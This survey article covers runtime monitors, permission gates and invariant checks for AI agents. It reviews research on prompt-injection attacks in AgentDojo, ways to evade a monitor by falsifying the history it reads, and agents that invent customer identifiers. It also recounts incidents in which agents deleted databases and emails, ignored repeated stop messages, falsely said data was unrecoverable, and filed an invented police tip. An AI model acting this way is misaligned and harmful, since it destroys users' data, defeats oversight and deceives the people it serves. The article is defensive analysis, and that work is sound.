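Agent A can't enforce this rule alone, because its own records look the same whether or not B is spending. By Ferrando's condition, no monitor that reads only those records can be exact. Showing both agents the shared total wouldn't solve the problem either, because if both read it before either has paid, both see 100,000 and go ahead. Database researchers call this failure write skew.

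One option is to divide the budget in advance. If each agent gets 50,000, each can check its own limit and the total stays within budget, but B can never make its purchase, even when A spends nothing. Similarly, when an agent creates a sub-agent, AESP reserves the sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget.

Sterling instead gives the decision to a "meta-agent", a program that checks a fixed list of invariants without using a language model. The other agents can read only their own part of the records and can only propose changes. The meta-agent can read all the records, accepts a proposal if the result would satisfy every invariant, and logs each decision with the reason. An agent can check a rule itself if the rule concerns only records it can read. The meta-agent is for rules that involve several agents' records, like the shared budget.

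In outline, the proof starts from records that satisfy the invariants. Only the meta-agent can change the records, and it never accepts a change that would break an invariant, so every later state also satisfies the invariants, even if an attacker controls the other agents.

The approach also works for limits other than a shared budget. Sterling developed it for Arizona's public health insurance, which limits detailed drug tests according to how long a patient has been abstinent. A patient abstinent for over 90 days can have three in 90 days, but a patient who has just relapsed can have only one every seven days. In the paper's example, a patient has a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. A billing agent with no record of the relapse would count this as the second of three permitted tests. But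 the relapse has moved the patient to the seven-day limit, so the insurance won't pay.

Sterling supplies working code for this application and for another that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The proof covers only the system's own records, so if money leaves the bank account by another route, the records can satisfy every invariant while the account is empty. A person with authority over the system can also approve changes that break the rules.

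### Authority that may shrink but not grow

Permissions don't behave like money. An agent that gives a helper permission to read a folder keeps its own permission, so two agents now have it and nothing has moved. What a system can require is that delegation never adds anything:

permissions of the helper ⊆ permissions of the parent.

A parent agent with read-only access to a folder may start a helper with read-only access or no access, but not one that can write to the folder.

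Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, built and tested a system based on this principle for agents that change themselves by learning skills, writing their own tools or starting copies. Such an agent can extend the list of things it may ask for, but this alone gives it no new authority over existing files or services. The rule has deliberate exceptions. The operator can grant more authority later, an agent that creates a new object gets access to it, and a package that the operator has approved can come with a private workspace. If authority could not be added from outside, an agent's permissions could only shrink, and it would eventually be unable to do new work.

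Agent libOS also prevents agents from multiplying a budget by delegating. Suppose an agent may make 100 tool calls and starts ten helpers, each with a limit of 100. If the system counted each helper separately, they could make 1,000 calls. Agent libOS counts every call against the limits of the helper and all its ancestors, so the agent and its helpers can make at most 100 calls in total.

Permissions with a limited number of uses come closest to a conserved quantity, because each use leaves one fewer. But if an agent used a one-time permission and somebody then started a copy of the agent from an earlier save, the copy could use the permission again. To prevent this, Agent libOS removes limited-use permissions when it starts such a copy. If a crash leaves it unclear whether an outside action took place, the system treats the permission as used and doesn't repeat the action.

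In 33 scripted tasks, Agent libOS carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and refused no permitted actions. When Zhang switched off the rule that narrows permissions for copies, one of 120 actions was unauthorised. The scripts attempted a fixed set of actions, so the tests don't show how often a real model would try to exceed its authority.

### What 273 states can show

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, approaches similar rules through model checking. Here a "model" is a simplified description of the software, and the checker lists every state the description can reach and tests the rules in each. For an agent that plans, uses tools and learns, there were 273 such states. Five rules held in all of them, including these three:

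- No tool runs without a token from a separate control program.
- The agent stays within its budget.
- The agent never gives itself authority to write.

Soni also deliberately added five faults to the model, and the checker found each one. This shows that the checker didn't pass the original model just because it approves everything.

The result is a proof about the description, not the running software. The description has only 273 states, so it can't represent a budget of 100,000 dollars to the nearest dollar, and therefore can't contain an arithmetic error like the one that emptied Cetus. The real code may also be able to reach a tool by a route that the description leaves out. Certora's proofs for Balancer had the same weakness because they applied to a simplified pool.

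To check that the model matches the code, Soni replays records of the software's behaviour through the model and treats any mismatch as a failure. The model of the system's core accepted a million legal traces and rejected one that bypassed the control program. The legal traces were synthetic, so they mainly test whether the model accepts legal behaviour. Monitors in the live system check the same rules, but only on a sample of events. The proofs also don't cover the parts that learn, such as the function that scores an action's risk. Soni acknowledges these limits and adds that all the results come from the project's own tests.

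### A robot that refuses everything after a halt

A robot that spills hot coffee can't revert the spill. SafeGate, a safety system for robots controlled by language models, therefore tries to reject dangerous tasks before they start. For each task it accepts, it draws up a contract of preconditions, invariants and abort conditions, which describe dangerous states. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe how the monitor then works:

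1. Before each action, it checks the preconditions for that action and the abort conditions.
2. The robot carries out the action.
3. The monitor checks the invariants, and the abort conditions again.
4. After any violation, it halts the robot and refuses every later action.

Suppose an invariant requires a robot with hot coffee to stay at least a metre from any child. SafeGate simulates the plan in advance, which should catch a route that leads past a child whose position is known. If a child walks over while the robot is moving, the monitor detects this only at the next check, when the robot may already be too close. The permanent halt stops the planning software from overriding the monitor, but it also stops the robot from backing away or putting the coffee down. Some DeFi designs avoid this problem by allowing risk-reducing operations during a pause.

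The published figures give almost no evidence of how well this monitor works. In a benchmark of 230 tasks, SafeGate accepted 92.8 per cent of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones, but the benchmark tested only the decision made before a task starts. In 30 simulated hazardous scenarios, SafeGate blocked every task at the outset, so there was no running task for the monitor to check. Obi and colleagues ran the monitor on a real robot and call it a useful shield, but give no rates.

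The contract's conditions concern things like where people are, which objects are hot and whether a door is open. They are bans and limits, and none requires a total to stay the same as the robot acts.

### Files, messages and advice

Moving or compressing a file should conserve its contents, but editing and deleting are supposed to change them. Soni's rules for an agent's memory make this distinction. Compressing the memory must keep everything retrievable, while deleting a record must also delete everything derived from it. The index must match the stored records exactly. These rules also held throughout a small model, which happens to have 273 states as well.

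Sending a message conserves little, because the sender still has the information afterward. A system can limit the number of messages, as Sterling's disclosure application does by capping how many reports one software maintainer receives in a given period, but this doesn't prevent leaks, since a single email can reveal a password. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay that sets out a research agenda, lists a limit on the number of bits that a secret and an agent's visible output may share. Barke and Murali describe this limit as an extension of current work that they did not find in the literature.

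Agent libOS uses a one-way rule for information. Each piece of data carries a sensitivity label, and anything that combines several pieces takes the highest of their labels. The system blocks a message whose label is too high for the recipient, unless a person gives one-time approval for that exact message. The approval leaves the label unchanged, so the next message needs a new check. As with FORGE, this depends on correct labels, and it can't stop an approved recipient from passing the information on.

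Advice has no total to conserve. The closest rule in Barke and Murali's list requires an appropriate source for every output. Applying it means checking each statement separately, and a person or another model still has to judge whether the source supports the statement.

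## How well do these monitors work in experiments with AI agents?

Monitors with fixed rules reliably stop the violations that the rules describe, but how often agents then complete their tasks varies a great deal. Blocking forbidden actions raised one small model's success rate on airline customer service tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. In another study with similar tasks, agents almost never finished a task without breaking a rule, with or without a monitor. Detecting attacks with general rules is harder. Five such rules caught about 70 per cent of successful attacks, but also flagged 29 per cent of harmless runs.

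### Five general rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested how many attacks a monitor can recognise without rules tailored to each application. The researchers used MonPoly, a monitor for rules about the order and timing of events, to check recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks. Because the runs were recorded, the monitor could raise an alarm but couldn't block anything. Each rule requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings and operating devices.

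Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, whose tasks contain instructions planted by an attacker. With GPT-4o as the agent, 1,931 of 6,680 attacks succeeded, and the monitor flagged 1,354 of these (70.1 per cent). It also flagged 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3 per cent). The researchers also used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one. The monitor flagged the harmful call in 347 of them (71.8 per cent). STAC has no harmless runs, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure how many false alarms the rules would cause.

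The results for AgentDojo depend heavily on the type of work:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4 per cent | 79.2 per cent |
| Workplace chat | 63.9 per cent | 15.4 per cent |
| Office work | 62.9 per cent | 21.7 per cent |
| Travel | 16.5 per cent | 11.1 per cent |

A banking agent is supposed to move money, so a rule against moving money without approval flags ordinary work as well as attacks.

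Even the average rate of false alarms is too high for a monitor that blocks actions. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, then in 1,000 runs the monitor would catch 7 of the 10 attacks and flag about 290 of the 990 harmless runs. Only one alarm in 42 would be real. The researchers recommend using the rules to choose which runs a person should review, and advise against using them to block actions.

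The alarms usually came early enough to be useful. In 52.4 per cent of the successful attacks, the monitor raised an alarm before the last harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent, it raised it at that call, when a gate could still block the call.

### Approvals that nobody could have given

The researchers attribute most of the false alarms to the recordings. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, which gives the task. The rule "no deletion without approval" therefore flags every deletion. A list of keywords such as "delete" and "pay" would have given the same results. Users do reply in STAC, but they approved something before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks.

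None of these recordings contains real timestamps either, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". MonPoly handled rules like this correctly on logs that the researchers wrote themselves, which confirms that the software works but not that such rules would stop many real attacks.

Some agents' traces are more informative than these. The researchers also examined 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. In 52.5 per cent of them, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how well monitors detect them.

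Useful history reduced false alarms where the recordings contained it. In the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule about transfers with one that flags only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data. The share of harmless runs flagged by the transfer rule alone fell from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection also fell, from 79 to 70 per cent. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 harmless runs with GPT-4o, but false alarms fell for 20 of the 22 models in the recordings and rose for none.

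This only helps if the history the monitor reads is genuine. When the researchers falsified the records of attacks that the monitor had flagged, the most effective falsifications hid at least 94 per cent of those attacks. They then changed the rule so that the monitor counted a payee as known only if the account details came from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped all the falsifications they tried, though it wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the system that answers the lookup. Both versions gave identical results on genuine records, so a developer who tests only on those can't tell which version is safe.

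Some harm also does not show up in the sequence of calls. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records, and many of its unsafe cases involve bad advice or private information in the agent's text. The five rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, so they are nearly useless for telling the two apart.

### Safe actions and safely completed tasks

In the remaining experiments, the agent can react when the monitor blocks an action. These experiments also have to measure safely completed tasks separately from safe actions, because an agent can avoid every violation by doing nothing.

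An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule. In one test from *Soteria*, a customer wanted to cancel two airline bookings. An agent without a monitor upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The policy requires the agent to check whether the customer has already taken any of the flights, but it never did. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the final bookings matched the expected ones. A stricter measure, often called the safe success rate, counts only tasks that the agent completes correctly without any violation.

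Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of success on τ-bench in *The Verifier Tax*. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, with three attempts at each. In the monitored version, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then, as verifier, checked the proposal against the policy. If the verifier rejected the action, the agent received the reason and could try again. After three rejections in a row, the last proposal went through anyway.

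| Model and setting | Completed, without → with verifier | Completed without a violation, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 23.3 per cent | 0.0 → 0.0 per cent |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 → 21.5 per cent | 0.0 → 0.6 per cent |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 25.3 per cent | 0.7 → 4.7 per cent |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 → 5.5 per cent | 2.6 → 2.9 per cent |

The paper emphasises that the verifier intercepted up to 94 per cent of violations while safe success mostly stayed below 5 per cent. (It describes the 94 per cent as a share of proposed actions in some places and of whole runs in others.) In the table, safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and in three of the four settings it was slightly higher with a verifier. These results don't support the wording of the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which lists the study as evidence that enforcement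 reduces safe success. The survey gives that evidence its lowest rating for certainty because nobody has replicated the study.

Most of the violations were invented identifiers. In one shop task, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues found invented identifiers in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. The survey suggests that agents turn to such tricks after being blocked, but this agent had no verifier to block it.

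The verifier also had instructions to approve every search for a customer, because the agent needs these searches to establish who the customer is. This made it unlikely to catch invented details in searches, but the researchers' audit counted all invented details as violations, including those in searches. This probably explains how the verifier could intercept 94 per cent of violations by one count while almost every completed task still contained one. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed rule that rejects any identifier the agent has not obtained from an earlier lookup, but they didn't test it.

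They also conclude that agents recover badly from blocks. This is true, but the agents did almost as badly when nothing went wrong:

| What happened during the run | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rejection and no software error | 21.3 per cent |
| Rejection only | 18.7 per cent |
| Software error only | 13.1 per cent |
| Both | 7.7 per cent |

A rejection alone was associated with a drop of less than three percentage points. The paper's summary also reports near-zero recovery rates in the shop, but the GPT-OSS-20B figure comes from only three safety rejections.

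Giving the agents more attempts would hardly have helped. Over 95 per cent of the time, when the verifier rejected a proposal, it did not reject the next one. It rejected three in a row in just 28 runs, for the same reason each time, and the agent completed the task in only one of them. The verifier's clearest drawback was extra computation, since agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as agents without one.

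### When blocking rescues the task

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) got much better results with gates written in ordinary code. They used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The simulated booking software carries out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final data were wrong but no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the transcript could easily have missed the problem.

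Blocking can help with such tasks because the correct result is often to change nothing. Suppose a customer lies about when they booked a ticket in order to cancel it. If the agent believes the lie, it cancels the booking and fails the task. A gate checks the real booking date, blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, which the agent can then explain to the customer. The task counts as a success because the booking is unchanged. On one task with a deceptive customer, agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without them succeeded in at most one of 16.

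The four gates covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. They raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks on which it succeeded in all five attempts rising from 8 to 26 per cent. The larger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points.

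Not all the gates were good. To check them, the researchers compared each blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution:

| Gate | Actions blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 161 | 161 |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Of the actions the baggage gate blocked, 95 per cent were legitimate. Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate. In a test that also included a fifth gate, it was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate, although only by 2 points. Removing the passenger gate raised success by 4 points, even though that gate had never blocked a legitimate action. This may be chance, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. On one task, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts.

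In the shop tasks, the tools already refuse most forbidden changes, so the gates had little left to block. The success rate on eight of those tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, but this drop is within the range of chance, and a bug in a gate caused part of it. The airline result may also be somewhat optimistic because the researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks throughout. Part of the gain may come from the reason the agent receives after a block, which works as a hint.

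### Checking a plan before the first action

A gate that considers one call at a time may block an agent only after it has made changes that leave no permitted way to finish. *Soteria* tries to prevent this by checking a whole plan in advance:

1. The model writes a plan as a small program, with the tool calls, their order and the conditions for each branch.
2. Dafny, a program that checks proofs, tests whether every call has valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible path obeys the policy.
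3. If the plan fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best one so far.
4. As the agent works, it sees the remaining steps of the plan, and a monitor still checks each call. After a block, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

Planning in advance also helps with obligations, which a gate can't enforce by blocking. If the policy requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, Dafny can reject a plan that leaves out this step.

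The researchers tested the system on 207 tasks with four models. They compared it with an unmonitored agent and three existing monitors, including AgentSpec. The table gives safe success, with the best of the four alternatives on the left of each arrow and the new system on the right:

| Model | Airline | Shop | Long file and document tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 per cent | 20.2 → 35.1 per cent | 2.3 → 11.6 per cent |
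| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 per cent | 38.6 → 45.6 per cent | 2.3 → 16.3 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 per cent | 31.6 → 56.1 per cent | 4.7 → 9.3 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 per cent | 46.5 → 90.4 per cent | 11.6 → 18.6 per cent |

Average safe success across the twelve combinations rose from about 27 to 47 per cent, or 1.7 times the rate of the best alternative. The system had no policy violations, while each alternative had some in every combination.

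The zero is unsurprising, like Agent-C's perfect scores, because the researchers counted violations of the same 98 rules that their monitor enforces. They also corrected some of these rules and added missing ones while checking the results. The size of the improvement is uncertain. When they ran GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks five times, safe success averaged 50.8 per cent with their monitor and 48.0 per cent with AgentSpec, a difference that could easily be chance. To save money, they allowed only three planning retries in that test instead of eight.

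Much of the gain in the shop came from getting the agent to act, which is useful but has little to do with preventing violations. Without a monitor, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in only 57 per cent of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it collected the information and then handed the customer to a human. With a plan that named the next step, it made the change every time.

The researchers added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks to separate the effects of planning and monitoring. With verified plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62 per cent of the tasks, but its safe success rate was only 38 per cent, with 22 violations. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and raised safe success to 62 per cent, without changing the completion rate. Checking the plans was therefore not enough to prevent violations, presumably because the agent didn't always follow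 them.

On the long file and document tasks, the rules reduced the number of tasks that two of the models completed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6 per cent with the rules and 30.2 per cent without a monitor, but more than half of the tasks it completed without a monitor involved a violation.

In conversations, the system has to make a new plan whenever the customer replies, which is expensive. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 12.5 cents with the system and 3.1 cents without a monitor. On the file and document tasks, which need only one plan, the system cost less than the unmonitored agent for all four models.

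### Blocking actions based on outdated information

An agent may check a fact correctly but act on it after it has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. For example, an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and decides to release it. Before the release goes through, the validation status may change to "failed", or someone may update an audit field. Both changes give the record a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe.

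The researchers ran scripted requests against a real PostgreSQL database and made changes at the worst possible moment:

| The guard blocks if | Unsafe actions, share of all requests | Harmless changes that led to a block | Requests completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5 per cent | 0 per cent | 54.5 per cent |
| Anything in the system has changed | 0 per cent | 100 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
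| The record has changed | 0 per cent | 80 per cent | 38.1 per cent |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 74.4 per cent |

The exact shares depend on the researchers' mix of harmful and harmless changes, but the ranking is clear for the hazards the rules covered. The guards that react to any change block so much legitimate work that fewer requests end safely than with no guard.

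However, the guard that checks specific conditions can miss hazards that its rules don't mention. Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, including an approval that expires just before the agent uses it, and the guard let all five through every time. The two cruder guards stopped three of them because the record had changed, without needing a rule for each hazard. Developers who replace a crude rule with a precise one may lose some protection against problems they haven't thought of.

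A guard's reliability also depends on how it gets its information. In another test, language models proposed the actions and stated which version of the record they had read. Some models often gave the wrong version number, which occasionally matched the new version. A guard that relied on the model's number allowed unsafe actions in 4.9 per cent of cases. When the software recorded the version itself, the guard allowed no unsafe actions.

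The check and the action also have to happen in a single step. In the scripted test, a program that checked the conditions and then acted in a separate step was no safer than one without a guard, because the researchers changed the data between the two steps.

### What the agent learns from a block

Zheng and colleagues also varied the message that an agent received after a block. They used 1,839 cases in which no retry was safe and counted how often four small models tried again anyway:

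| What the message contained | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2 per cent |
| The record has changed, with the current data | 26.6 per cent |
| A condition for the action has failed, with the current data | 5.2 per cent |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6 per cent |

When a guard blocks an action, a clearer message makes the agent less likely to retry it, though the guard must still stop any retries. Llama-3.2-3B retried 96.5 per cent of the time after the least informative message and 4.6 per cent after the most specific one. Clear messages are an easy improvement for any gate, but they don't guarantee that the agent will finish its task. The agents in Sah and colleagues' study also received reasons when their actions were blocked, and still failed most of their tasks.

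### Why the results differ

The two studies measured success differently, so the seemingly opposite results for Reddy and colleagues' gates and Sah and colleagues' verifier are not directly comparable. Reddy and colleagues counted a task as a success if the final data were right, even if the agent had skipped a required confirmation. Sah and colleagues' safe success rate excludes such runs. If we compare only completion rates on airline tasks, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's rate by 12.4 points, while the verifier raised GPT-OSS-20B's by 0.6 points and lowered GLM-4-9B's by 3.4.

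The remaining difference probably comes more from the monitors than from the agents, because all three models are small and completed between 22 and 30 per cent of the airline tasks without help. A gate in code looks up the booking date and compares it with the limit, whereas the verifier was the same model as the agent and was therefore likely to make the same mistakes. The gates' rules also targeted mistakes that made airline tasks fail, while the most common violation in the shop, an invented identifier, often didn't prevent the agent from completing the task.

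The agents also had different chances to recover. Sah and colleagues limited conversations to 15 turns for GPT-OSS-20B and 30 for GLM-4-9B. Longer conversations didn't help GPT-OSS-20B much, but GLM-4-9B completed 28.7 per cent of the airline tasks within 30 turns and only 17.3 per cent within 15. *Soteria* gives the agent a route to follow after a block, and its tests included much stronger models.

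The results from the replayed attacks are not directly comparable with these results, because the recordings don't show how the agents would have reacted to a block. The live experiments with τ-bench and its successor can't fill this gap, because they include deceptive customers but no planted instructions. The replay study's researchers would most like a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations, in which customers can approve actions, with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

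## Would declared rules have prevented real accidents with AI agents?

In three of the four incidents below, an agent deleted data that its user wanted to keep. Each time, the agent broke a rule that software could have checked before the deletion, so a gate could have prevented the damage. But the rule seems to have existed only as text for the language model to read. In the fourth, an agent sent the police an invented tip about a murder, probably without breaking any written rule that software could have checked.

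| Incident | Existing rule | Where the rule was | Could a gate have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026: an agent deletes a company's database | No destructive commands unless the user asks | In the prompt | Yes, at the deletion request |
| Replit, July 2025: an agent deletes a live database | No changes during a freeze | Apparently only in instructions | Yes, at the first change |
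| Meta researcher's inbox, February 2026: an agent deletes emails | Suggest deletions, then wait | In the conversation | Yes, at the first deletion |
| Police tip, July 2026: an agent invents a witness account | No logins, purchases or "destructive" submissions, among other bans | In the prompt | Only with a stricter rule |

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for their bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what it did:

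1. It ran into a mismatched login credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.
2. It needed an access token for this, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the database that PocketOS's customers were using, along with its backups.

This took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he helped the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

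Crane and Railway agree on the request and on where the agent found the token, but not on why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he complains that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Apart from a login system for outside apps, the narrower types restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation. A token restricted to PocketOS's live project might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

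The two accounts also differ on the backups. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab, writing later, reports that Railway recovered all of it. He says the backups only looked unavailable in Railway's interface and that the company keeps further copies elsewhere.

The agent's reasons are much less certain than its actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and the explanation may not match how the model reached its decision.

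One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so a gate that enforced this rule literally would have allowed the deletion. The general rule that researchers tested on recorded attacks forbids any deletion without earlier approval, so it does cover this case. However, the agent's command sent a web request, and a gate on the developer's computer would have had to detect the deletion inside it.

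Railway's software could easily detect the deletion, but it had no way to check whether Crane wanted it. The request carried a valid token, just as the Chainflip thief's payments carried valid signatures. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as one by text message. This would have stopped the agent, but it would also stop customers' unattended scripts.

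Railway chose to delay deletions instead. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), customers can now undo such deletions for 48 hours. That would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Before the accident, Railway's website already offered the same 48 hours, but its API did not. Euler made a similar mistake when it left its collateral check out of one function.

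Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's Model Context Protocol server and argues that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent that finds a token on the developer's machine, as the one at PocketOS did, can bypass those tools.

### A freeze in name only

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, and the agent had instructions to wait for human approval.

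Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He responded to the complaints by saying that the company was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. This suggests, but does not establish, that the freeze was only an instruction that no software enforced.

A freeze is among the easiest rules to check, because any change the agent makes to the live database while it lasts is a violation. A gate only has to check whether the freeze is on and whether a change comes from the agent, not whether the change is sensible. It has to check the source because customers may still be using the database.

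Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from production databases automatically. Masad announced in a post quoted by LatestLY that the company had begun doing so. An agent that can reach only the development copy can't delete customers' data, whether or not anyone has declared a freeze.

Neither measure deals with what the agent wrote afterwards. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently. A monitor that checks only tool calls would have missed this false statement because it was ordinary text in a reply. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. According to NDTV, he also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

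### The instruction that disappeared

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026), who quotes her posts on his blog, also describes the screenshot she published. It shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk while she wrote to it from her phone:

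| Time | Yue's message |
|---|---|
| 6:00 pm | She asks what the agent is doing |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" |
| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" |

The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it.

Yue blames compaction, in which an agent's software shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and she believes the agent lost her instruction when the software compacted the conversation. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that nobody has published the session logs and that OpenClaw's developers have not published an analysis. The screenshot is good evidence that the agent ignored her messages, but her explanation of the cause is unconfirmed. She may also have permanently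 lost few emails, since one of the commands mentions moving emails to the trash, and most email services let users restore them from there for a while.

The first deletion broke the rule whether the model had forgotten, misread or disregarded it, so the cause hardly matters for a gate. If separate software had stored the rule and the record of Yue's approval, compaction could not have removed either. According to CoClaw, OpenClaw's documentation describes plans that wait for the user's approval before any tool runs, but the public record doesn't show whether Yue had set this up.

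"No more actions after the user says stop" is also a checkable rule if software acts on the message before the model interprets it. CoClaw reports that OpenClaw's documentation lists phrases such as "stop" and "that's enough" for this purpose. None of Yue's messages consisted of such a phrase alone, which might explain why they had no effect, but this is only a guess without the logs. A working stop command would have helped her because the agent deleted emails over several minutes, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything.

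### A tip from a witness who did not exist

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, but the website contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length.

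The harm was small. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that the website had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had minimal real-world effects.

The model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A gate could check for logins and purchases fairly easily, but deciding whether a submission is "destructive" takes judgement. A false witness account can waste investigators' time and hurt a grieving family, but someone who wrote that rule for a web agent may have been thinking of deleted data.

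The totals would not have raised suspicion either, because the form exists to receive tips and the police received only one more. PocketOS noticed within minutes that its data were gone, but the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

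A ban on submitting any form would have stopped the tip, and software can check such a ban. But it would also have blocked many of the harmless tasks the test was meant to produce, because search boxes and booking pages are forms too. A list of approved websites would hardly have suited a test on random pages. Alternatively, a second model checking the content might well have detected that the first had no source for its claim to have seen someone, though such checks can miss unsupported claims and flag supported ones.

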